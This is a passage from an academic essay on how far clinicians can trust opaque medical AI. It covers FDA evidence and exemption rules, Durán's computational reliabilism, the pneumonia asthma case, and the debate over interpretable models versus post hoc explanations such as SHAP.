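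These figures probably understate the evidence, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial not linked there, including one that began after clearance. Simpler tests are also much more common than registered trials. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found that about half had reported a study of clinical performance by the time of authorisation. For a quarter of the devices, the documents stated that there had been no such study. Randomised evidence is rare, however, and public summaries for the 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023 contained data from randomised trials for only six.

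Not every device needs a trial the size of MASAI. If software only measures a tumour that a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand, comparing the two sets of measurements may be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that missing public evidence doesn't prove the FDA has been careless, since the agency has other ways of monitoring devices. But doctors and hospitals can't check unpublished evidence themselves.

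The same researchers want developers to provide evidence in stages, much as drug companies do. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that they recommend prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance, and trials of more than 2,000 at several centres afterwards. These studies would be a large improvement, but they would still be too small to answer some questions. At MASAI's rates, a screening trial with 2,000 women would average fewer than two interval cancers in each group.

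None of this refutes London, who asked for prospective trials before hospitals adopted a system. But it means a hospital can't defend a typical cleared device by comparing it to lithium. Psychiatrists trust lithium because of trials, and most of these devices have no known trial of that kind.

### When reviewable reasons replace testing

American law also lets some medical software reach the market without FDA review, provided clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets it. The current version of this guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the agency had issued three weeks earlier.

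Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as ECG traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

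The first criterion excludes EchoNext, REDMOD and the software in MASAI from the exemption, however well their developers might explain them. The exemption is meant for software such as a program that matches a kidney patient's records to published guidelines and lists the treatments those guidelines support. A doctor can check the match by reading the guidelines and the records.

The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. It does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device. It reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

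The FDA's reading of "the basis" for a recommendation is broader than an explanation of the particular output. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected information on her patient. The FDA lists machine learning among the possible methods, and adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It does not say whether a network that no one can explain could qualify by disclosing its track record. If it could, a doctor might review "the basis" by learning how often the network is right, without learning why it made this recommendation.

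In effect, the law accepts reasons that a doctor can review in place of testing before sale. This is sensible where she can easily check the answer, as in the kidney example, just as we don't require randomised trials of textbooks. But a doctor who can review the reasons may not do so, and the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. She may also review the reasons and find them convincing when they are wrong, as surgeons who performed radical mastectomies could have done.

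The exemption has also become easier to use. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), concluded that the January changes would let more products reach the market without FDA review. A developer whose software does not qualify needs the FDA's permission to sell it, but rarely has to run a trial like MASAI to get it. For most AI devices so far, the developer has had to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

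## Computational reliabilism: trusting outputs because the process is reliable

Without a trial like MASAI, a hospital has to judge a system's reliability from other evidence. Computational reliabilism is a theory about which evidence counts and why it can justify believing an output that nobody can explain. The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán developed it with several colleagues, first for computer simulations and later for medical AI.

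### From Goldman to algorithms

The reliabilism that Krishnan favours goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called process reliabilism. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing that it is there, because eyesight is usually accurate in such conditions. She doesn't need to know how eyes work, or even to have wondered whether hers are reliable. A lucky guess isn't justified, even when it is true. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) borrows Goldman's comparison with espresso machines. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good espresso from a bad machine is just luck.

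Durán and Formanek wanted to answer the worry that nobody can check every step of a large computation. They point out that mathematicians face something similar. No one can examine every whole number, yet mathematicians prove things about all of them, because they have methods they can rely on, such as induction. For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's principle roughly as follows:

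According to computational reliabilism, someone who believes a claim at a given time as a result of a reliable computer simulation is justified in believing it at that time.

Here S is a person and p is any claim about the simulation's results. If we extend the principle to EchoNext, p might be "this patient has a raised risk of structural heart disease", and m would be the network.

Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, whose theory allows a person to be justified without having any reason to think the process reliable. They accept this for the simulation itself, but they require a researcher who relies on a method of checking simulations to give reasons for trusting that method. Suppose a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by placing households at random. If its random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the model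 is.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation checks that its results match real-world measurements.

Robustness analysis means comparing different models to see whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, which is a reason to think the timing was not an artifact of either model. In the second model, 5–10% more of the population fell ill, which the researchers traced to its cruder assumptions about who meets whom.

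The other two sources are expert knowledge and the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, from which programmers learn which techniques tend to work. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but give it more weight in fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce.

Durán and Jongsma brought the theory into medicine with an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system that calculated it is reliable. Not all of the four sources carry over easily to medicine. Engineers can check whether a climate simulation solves its equations correctly, but no one has equations that lead from an ECG to a diagnosis, so evidence that a diagnostic system is reliable has to come mostly from validation. In *Response to our reviewers*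 (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to critics that the list is open and that a system's own estimate of its uncertainty could be added to it.

### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, replaces the four sources with a longer and looser set of *reliability indicators*, which are methods, metrics, practices and bodies of expertise that count as evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Durán compares them to our reasons for trusting a microscope. We trust it because its makers applied the laws of optics, its user is skilled, and other scientists can dispute what the user reports seeing.

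The first type of indicator is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and how developers collect data and handle faults. For instance, researchers can compare a system's predictions of how a patient's disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Indicators can also count against a system. Software faults in Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm.

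The second type is scientific practice, which concerns whether developers built accepted concepts and theories into the system and consulted the right experts. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used early in the pandemic to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system works from a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. For contrast, Durán imagines a second system that picks the same drug purely from patterns in data. Durán argues that researchers should believe the second system's result only after they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and clinical trials have shown that the drug is worth using.

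The third type is social assessment, in which scientists and others debate a system's outputs and try to replicate them. After the BenevolentAI team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that it might weaken the body's defences against viruses and so harm patients whose immune systems were already weak. The team largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. The debate helped establish which patients the suggestion was acceptable for.

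Durán does not rank the indicators or say how to weigh them when they conflict. They come in degrees, they can go out of date, and a system that has good indicators in one place may lack them in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

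### A score of 0.954 and an unreliable network

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Its AUROC was 0.954. An AUROC, like *rECHOmmend*'s 0.91, measures how often a network correctly ranks a random pair of cases, one from each group. Durán instead takes the 0.954 to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly.

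Wu and Zhang tested whether the network had merely memorised its examples. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. They also changed the network's design and got similar results. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

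The network does well on technical performance, but Durán still counts it as unreliable. Its two categories have no connection to criminology, psychology or law, although what counts as a crime depends on the law and social conditions. Durán calls this approach "just a bunch of data analysis". A model can also be highly accurate and still misrepresent the world. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of planets but misdescribed how they move. Developers can also often raise a score by choosing favorable data and settings.

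This verdict is harder to reconcile with Durán's definition, on which a reliable system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. A network that was right about 95% of faces would seem to meet that definition whatever criminologists think. Durán could treat the missing science as evidence that the network would do worse on other faces, and does doubt that it would keep its accuracy on a larger and more varied set. Or the link to science could be a further condition, which a system must meet however often it is right. The published chapter states that people do not assess reliability by high predictive accuracy. The preprint, *Beyond transparency* (2025), has "not exclusively" instead, which fits better with Durán's view that good technical performance is necessary.

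We don't need the further condition to reject the network. Its labels record what police and courts did, and a wanted person may be innocent. The mix of photographs also makes the network look more reliable than it is. About 39% of the people in the collection had convictions or were wanted. If we generously assume that the network is right about 95% of these people and 95% of the rest, roughly 93% of its "criminal" labels would be correct. In a town where only 1% of people have convictions or are wanted, about 16% of those labels would be correct.

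A strict demand for scientific grounding need not rule out EchoNext, even though it also finds patterns that no theory predicted. Durán accepts pattern-finding systems if experts can assess their outputs against what they already know. Cardiologists understand the disease that EchoNext detects, and an echocardiogram can show whether a flagged patient has it. Experts can't check the face network's outputs this way. If it labels a man with a clean record as a criminal, no test will show whether the label is wrong or he committed a crime and was never caught.

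Durán also uses this case to argue against transparency, saying it would be circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. That is true, but one of our best reasons to distrust this network is that its only input was faces, and we can know that without an explanation of any particular output. Durán concedes in a note that a post hoc explanation might also reveal that the network used nothing relevant to crime.

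### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma have a more general argument against relying on explanations, which is that transparency only moves the problem. Suppose an opaque system classifies a mole as a melanoma, and a second program attributes this result to the mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor may find the explanation convincing, especially if it comes with a coloured map of the image. But she still needs a reason to believe it, because the second program may itself be opaque and may have left out variables that mattered. If she needs a third program to explain the second, she will need a fourth to explain the third.

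The argument is a good warning against accepting post hoc explanations without checking them. It does not apply to a model simple enough for a person to follow directly, because no second program is involved. It also depends on a stricter standard for the explaining program than Durán and Jongsma set for the diagnostic one. If a good record can justify believing an opaque diagnosis, it should also justify believing an opaque explanation. Researchers can test explanations too. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) lists several methods, such as covering the parts of an image that an explanation highlights and checking whether the system then does worse. A doctor who accepts computational reliabilism could stop the regress at an explaining program that has done well on such tests.

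Durán and Jongsma leave some role for transparency. They write that more of it is "not always necessary", but later call it necessary, though insufficient, for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi point out this conflict in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* and think the first claim fits computational reliabilism better.

Durán and Jongsma use an example to show why a justified belief is not enough for action. An algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups want to put safety first and may fully trust the warning, so more evidence that the algorithm is reliable would not settle their disagreement.

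### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, thinks that the severity of errors matters to belief as well as to action. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) reports this objection from a talk Humphreys gave in 2020. Suppose a face-matching system has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then makes one egregious mistake. Its error rate barely changes, yet Humphreys thinks we may no longer regard it as reliable. We sometimes judge people this way. If a cardiologist with thousands of good readings behind her diagnosed a heart attack from a machine that wasn't connected to anyone, we would wonder how she had arrived at her earlier readings.

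Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included modules from the earlier Ariane 4. One of them converted a measure of horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, and on the new rocket the value was too large to fit. The software's success on Ariane 4 was poor evidence that it would work on a rocket that flew differently.

Durán accepts that such errors are a serious challenge. The proposed reply is to find out which reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and Durán suggests a different response to each kind of failure:

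- If the error may have been a random fault, run the system again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, suspend trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the system.
- If a better indicator becomes available, adopt it, even if that means giving up a belief in the system's outputs.
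- If an indicator was missing altogether, let experts examine the output and, where necessary, override the earlier assessment.

The last response comes from the case of NarxCare, software that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name. A doctor who checked her medical history could have found the mistake. Durán wants doctors to check only critical outputs this way, not every output.

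The first test is little use for most trained networks, which normally give the same output for the same input, so almost all their errors would count as systematic. The other responses are sensible, but they mostly depend on someone noticing an error. Kathryn's flag was an accusation, which gave her doctors a reason to look again. If EchoNext gives a low score to a patient with a failing valve, the error may be just as serious, but nothing about the score would prompt a check.

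Durán also argues that Humphreys's standard may be too strict, since every method makes mistakes and some will be serious. On this view, BenevolentAI remained reliable despite baricitinib's danger to people with weak immune systems, because it was still reliable for everyone else.

### Reliable for which patients?

A system can thus be reliable for one group of patients and unreliable for another, and every patient belongs to many groups at once. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *generality problem*. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 patients:

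| | Patients | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common cases | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Rare cases | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If a clinician knows that her patient has a rare condition, the system's 77% accuracy on rare cases is a better guide to whether its output is right than its overall accuracy, which mostly describes people unlike her patient. If specialists are right in 88% of both common and rare cases, the system is more accurate than they are overall, but she would do better to ask a specialist about this patient.

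But she could also narrow the group that gave the 77% figure. Perhaps ten of the rare patients also had pacemakers, and the system was right about only five of them. If her patient has a pacemaker too, the figure would seem to be 50%. She could go on adding details until the group contained only this patient. For a group of one, the system is either always right or always wrong, so its "reliability" would just be whether the output is true, which is what she wanted to find out.

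Small groups also provide weak evidence. If a system is right in 77 of 100 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 84%. If it is right in five of ten, the range is roughly 20% to 80%. A reasonable rule is for the clinician to use the narrowest group that she can recognise, that she has enough data on, and that the system is likely to perform differently on.

But this rule concerns her evidence, while Goldman's theory makes justification depend on how reliable the process actually is. If she doesn't know that the patient's condition is rare, her evidence supports a figure of 95%, even though the system is right only 77% of the time for patients like this one. A reliabilist has to say which description of the process counts, and Goldman's theory alone doesn't settle that.

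Durán writes that a reliable system gives true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", but offers no general method for choosing that range. Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, thinks that any claim about reliability needs such a method. Experts can often choose well when they understand which differences matter. For example, they would not assume that a system tested only on adults works on newborn babies. The choice is harder for an opaque network. Medical knowledge might suggest that a pacemaker could cause errors, but no one can be sure without measuring the network's results on patients who have one, and developers may not have thought of every group worth measuring.

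### Reliable in whose hands?

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computer alone. The theory is about justified beliefs, and a belief forms only when a person reads and interprets the output. Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, designed for radiation emergencies. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same label can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one user and an unreliable one in another.

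The robot also draws a map of radiation, but its developers designed the map for solid sources. A police officer who doesn't know this might believe a contaminated laboratory is safe.

Durán now accepts that the relevant process includes the setting in which people use the algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán has not worked out the consequences. One consequence is that when cardiologists have seen EchoNext's score, we should base our trust in their conclusions on their 69%, not the network's 77%.

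Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the higher the stakes, the more often a process must produce true beliefs to count as reliable. They support this with a well-known example from epistemology. A woman wants to deposit a cheque on Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back the next day, because she remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would cost her a small fine, most of us would say she knows that the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, we might say that she doesn't know and ought to check. Similarly, a system that is right 95% of the time might be reliable enough for sorting appointment letters but not for calculating chemotherapy doses.

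Other philosophers reply that her evidence is the same in both cases, so she knows the same thing in both. The stakes change only what she should do. This disagreement makes little difference to a hospital, which needs better evidence before using a system for something dangerous either way. It matters more for Humphreys's objection. If the threshold rises with the stakes, a reliabilist can explain why a system that may cause a disaster is not reliable enough, even though its error rate is very low. If it doesn't, the severity of errors is a reason to be cautious about acting on the system's outputs, but not to doubt them.

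### Who can vouch for the result?

Scientists constantly rely on work they cannot check themselves. According to a widely held view, this reliance depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. Koskinen bases an objection on this view in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*. If a researcher has classified thousands of images, a colleague can ask what criteria she used. If an opaque network did the classifying, the researcher cannot say why it put an image in a particular category, so she cannot guarantee that the choices involved were acceptable. Koskinen names Durán and Formanek among those who address opacity but not who is responsible for the result.

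Peters replies, much as Zerilli and colleagues did, that human minds are opaque too, so this standard would rule out trust in human scientists. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training and cite her record, and her colleagues accept this as a justification. Peters argues that an opaque system with a good post hoc explanation could offer a similar justification. Its developers can also take responsibility for it, because they choose the data, test the system and retrain it when they find faults.

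This is a good answer to Koskinen, but only a partial defence of computational reliabilism, because Peters denies holding that reliability is enough. The conditions for trusting developers include accuracy, testing by experts and continued monitoring, but also explanations that are understandable and sufficiently faithful to what the system did. The neuroradiologist example suggests why explanations are needed. Her training and record are facts about her, but a colleague can look for the plaques on the patient's scan. EchoNext's developers can describe its training and record, but to offer anything like the plaques, they would need an explanation that marks something on the ECG that a cardiologist can recognise as a sign of disease.

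### Whether reasons come back in

On Goldman's original theory, a clinician could be justified in believing the outputs of a system that no one had ever tested, as long as it was in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek's theory is less bold. Ferrario and Loi point out that it relies on *tested* reliability, which even someone who thinks justification requires evidence can accept. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires reasons, but they come from evidence that the system is reliable rather than from its workings, and people have to assess that evidence.

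Their assessment can lead to a regress of its own. A researcher who trusts a system because it passed a test needs reasons to trust the test, and those reasons may depend on further methods. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. The problem is less serious when the chain leads to something people can check directly, such as whether an echocardiogram showed a leaking valve, and more serious when the indicators conflict. One hospital might adopt a network because it did well on 50,000 patients, while another might reject it because no one can connect its scores to what doctors know about the disease. Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators, so the hospitals would have to resolve the disagreement themselves.

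Most clinicians could not assess the indicators themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using recognised standards and, in some cases, something like clinical trials. The certifiers would need a "construction model", their term for a description of the system's main parts, the design choices behind them and the problems its developers foresee. This is much less than an explanation of each output, but it means that reliabilists still need some transparency. A certifier who didn't know that the robot's map was designed for solid sources of radiation might never think to test it in a contaminated laboratory.

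## The case for models and explanations that people can follow

A certifier can test only for weaknesses that somebody suspects. In the 1990s, researchers studying pneumonia found a dangerous weakness that nobody had suspected, and they found it because one of their models was simple enough to read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the case and presents a newer model that people can also read.

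### The pneumonia model

Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors. They also tried a program that learns readable rules, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

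Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors still thought the rule probably described a real pattern in the data, because hospitals usually treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively, sending them straight to intensive care.

The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and a hospital that relied on it might have sent asthmatic patients home. Measuring its accuracy on test cases did not reveal this danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had usually received intensive care too, so its predictions of low risk were right.

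The researchers knew several ways to correct the network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they gave up the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk, for example, if they too had received extra care. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

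Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a *generalised additive model* on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Such a model adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that a computer fits to the data and a doctor can look at. A few extra terms each combine two features, such as age and cancer. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total into a probability of death. A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the score of a patient with both, the total is about −0.85 and the risk is about 30%.

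The new model also rated asthma as protective, but the researchers could delete that term or redraw it. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s team had not noticed these patterns. The curve for heart rate looked so odd that the researchers checked the data and found no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

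The additive model's AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than two opaque methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). It also roughly matched the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression (0.843) by about 0.02 on these records.

### Right answer, different question

London replies, much as Ratti and Zuchowski do, that the network correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die given the care that such patients usually receive. Every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment, so no one could tell from the records how much danger a patient would have been in without it. With detailed records of who received which treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous outside intensive care. London therefore argues that people should use a model only for the task on which it has been tested.

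Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts much of this. The original model is correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

They disagree about how people would discover the problem. London's rule protects asthmatic patients only if somebody notices that deciding whom to admit differs from predicting who will die under normal care. The project's researchers and doctors did not notice this until they read the asthma rule. The prospective trial that London also requires might have revealed the mistake, but only after the network had sent some asthmatic patients home.

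However, the case does not show that hospitals must rely on a readable model. The readable rules came from a second model trained on the same data as the network, so a hospital could use such a model to search for problems and then rely on the opaque one. Caruana and colleagues answer that because the network was more accurate than the rules, it may have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules missed.

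### How much accuracy do readable models cost?

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretable models should replace opaque ones altogether where the stakes are high. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or previous arrests, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well.

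Rudin adds that a readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand its results can find and fix faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more.

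Rudin's best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of only three rules. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

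This is good evidence against COMPAS but weaker against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. It shows that courts can use a secret system without gaining any accuracy. Rudin reports that more complicated machine learning methods do no better at predicting reoffending, but that may be because reoffending is hard to predict from age and criminal record with any method.

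Newer comparisons suggest that models people can follow lose only a little accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested four kinds of opaque model on real tabular data. The opaque models had an average AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque models therefore ranked about 17 more pairs correctly than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions between features, which a purely additive model leaves out. Caruana's version of the additive model includes some of these interactions.

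A developer who finds that one simple model performs worse than an opaque one has not shown that every simple model would. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no classification, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Some of the most compact models also took much longer to train.

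But opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote, including on tabular data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of a general-purpose neural network for tables, ranks models on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, in which a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of tasks. On classification, the new network was rated 1845 and the best of the older tree-based methods 1411. However, Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a network that was very slightly better on every data set would still get a very high rating. The leaderboard also compares opaque models with one another. It gives us reason to think that the gap between opaque and readable models has grown since the older methods were the best available, but we can't tell from it by how much.

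Readable models are at a greater disadvantage with images and signals. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep networks as generally the best performers when data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. EchoNext receives an ECG as a long series of voltages, and a curve showing how risk varies with the 400th voltage would mean nothing to a cardiologist. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy, for instance by making them compare a new case with similar earlier ones. That would help, but it falls far short of letting people follow the whole calculation.

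Rudin proposes two possible laws. One would ban opaque systems from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. London could accept this, since it would not make decisions about patients less accurate. The other would require anyone introducing an opaque system to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see how many correct diagnoses it would lose by choosing the interpretable model, instead of relying on a general view about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

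### When a less accurate model helps more patients

Patients may do better with the readable model even if the opaque one is more accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues, as Buijsman does, that a system's benefits depend on how doctors respond to it. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Such rejection is more common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

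Suppose that 1,000 people are ill. An opaque system flags 900 of them, but doctors act on only 70% of its flags, so 630 people get treatment. A readable system flags 850, and doctors act on 80% of those flags, so 680 get treatment. The less accurate system helps 50 more people. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard therefore suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference.

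They also point out that doctors do not always want the most accurate system. In one study, some pathologists wanted software only to mark suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. Such a pathologist may care more about seeing why the software marked an area than about how often it is right.

The argument is a convincing warning, but it doesn't show that readable systems usually help more patients. With my invented percentages, the opaque system would help more patients if doctors acted on 80% of its flags too, and experiments on whether explanations improve decisions have had mixed results. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also argue that developers have reason to build readable systems even if doctors' preference for them is only prejudice, since doctors won't use the alternative. A hospital might reasonably respond by training its doctors instead. Neither side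 wants a general rule to settle the matter before trials have measured the effect on patients.

### How a feature-importance score is made

Many developers hope to avoid the choice by keeping the opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the patient's features. Suppose that an opaque model predicts a 30% risk of death for an elderly pneumonia patient with a high fever, and that the average patient's risk is 10%. SHAP asks what the model would predict with less information:

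| Information about this patient | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Fever only | 14% |
| Age and fever | 30% |

Adding age first raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding it after fever raises the risk by 16 points, from 14% to 30%. Age's SHAP score is the average of these two increases, which is 13 points. Fever's score is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The two scores add up to the 20-point difference between this patient's risk and the average risk.

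To find the risk for "age only", the program keeps the patient's age, fills in the other features from other patients' records and averages the model's predictions. Some of these combinations may be impossible, such as a pregnant 90-year-old, and the model's predictions for them may be strange. The 46 features in the pneumonia data also allow about 70 trillion combinations of known and unknown features, so programs have to sample them or take shortcuts.

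The scores leave things out as well. The 13 points for age conceal that age matters more in patients with a fever. Selbæk and Hammer measured how much such summaries lose by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations alone. On their scale, 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average prediction. SHAP scored 0.80. LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of a case, scored 0.54, or 0.76 after they rescaled its results. (Their test averages many patients' explanations into one curve per feature, so it may understate how well an explanation fits a single patient.)

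Still, with a method like this, the pneumonia researchers might not have needed luck to find the problem with asthma. Asthma would probably have received a negative score, and a doctor would have asked why. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network for reading chest X-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs, and Rudin thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed the mistake.

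### Do these explanations give real understanding?

Rudin nevertheless argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that race mattered in the imitation and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

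Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with one map of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and another of the evidence that it is a flute. The two maps look almost the same. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung can't tell from the map what evidence the network found there.

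In a 2021 *Science* article, Babic, Gerke and colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding". A doctor who reads a plausible explanation feels that she understands the system, but she has only a rationalisation from a second program. They warn that changing a few pixels in an image can lead to a very different explanation, and that such explanations may mislead investigators after an accident.

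Unlike Rudin, they would let hospitals keep using black boxes. For most diagnostic tools they side with London, and want regulators to rely on well-designed clinical trials instead of demanding explanations. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, so that the procedure is fair.

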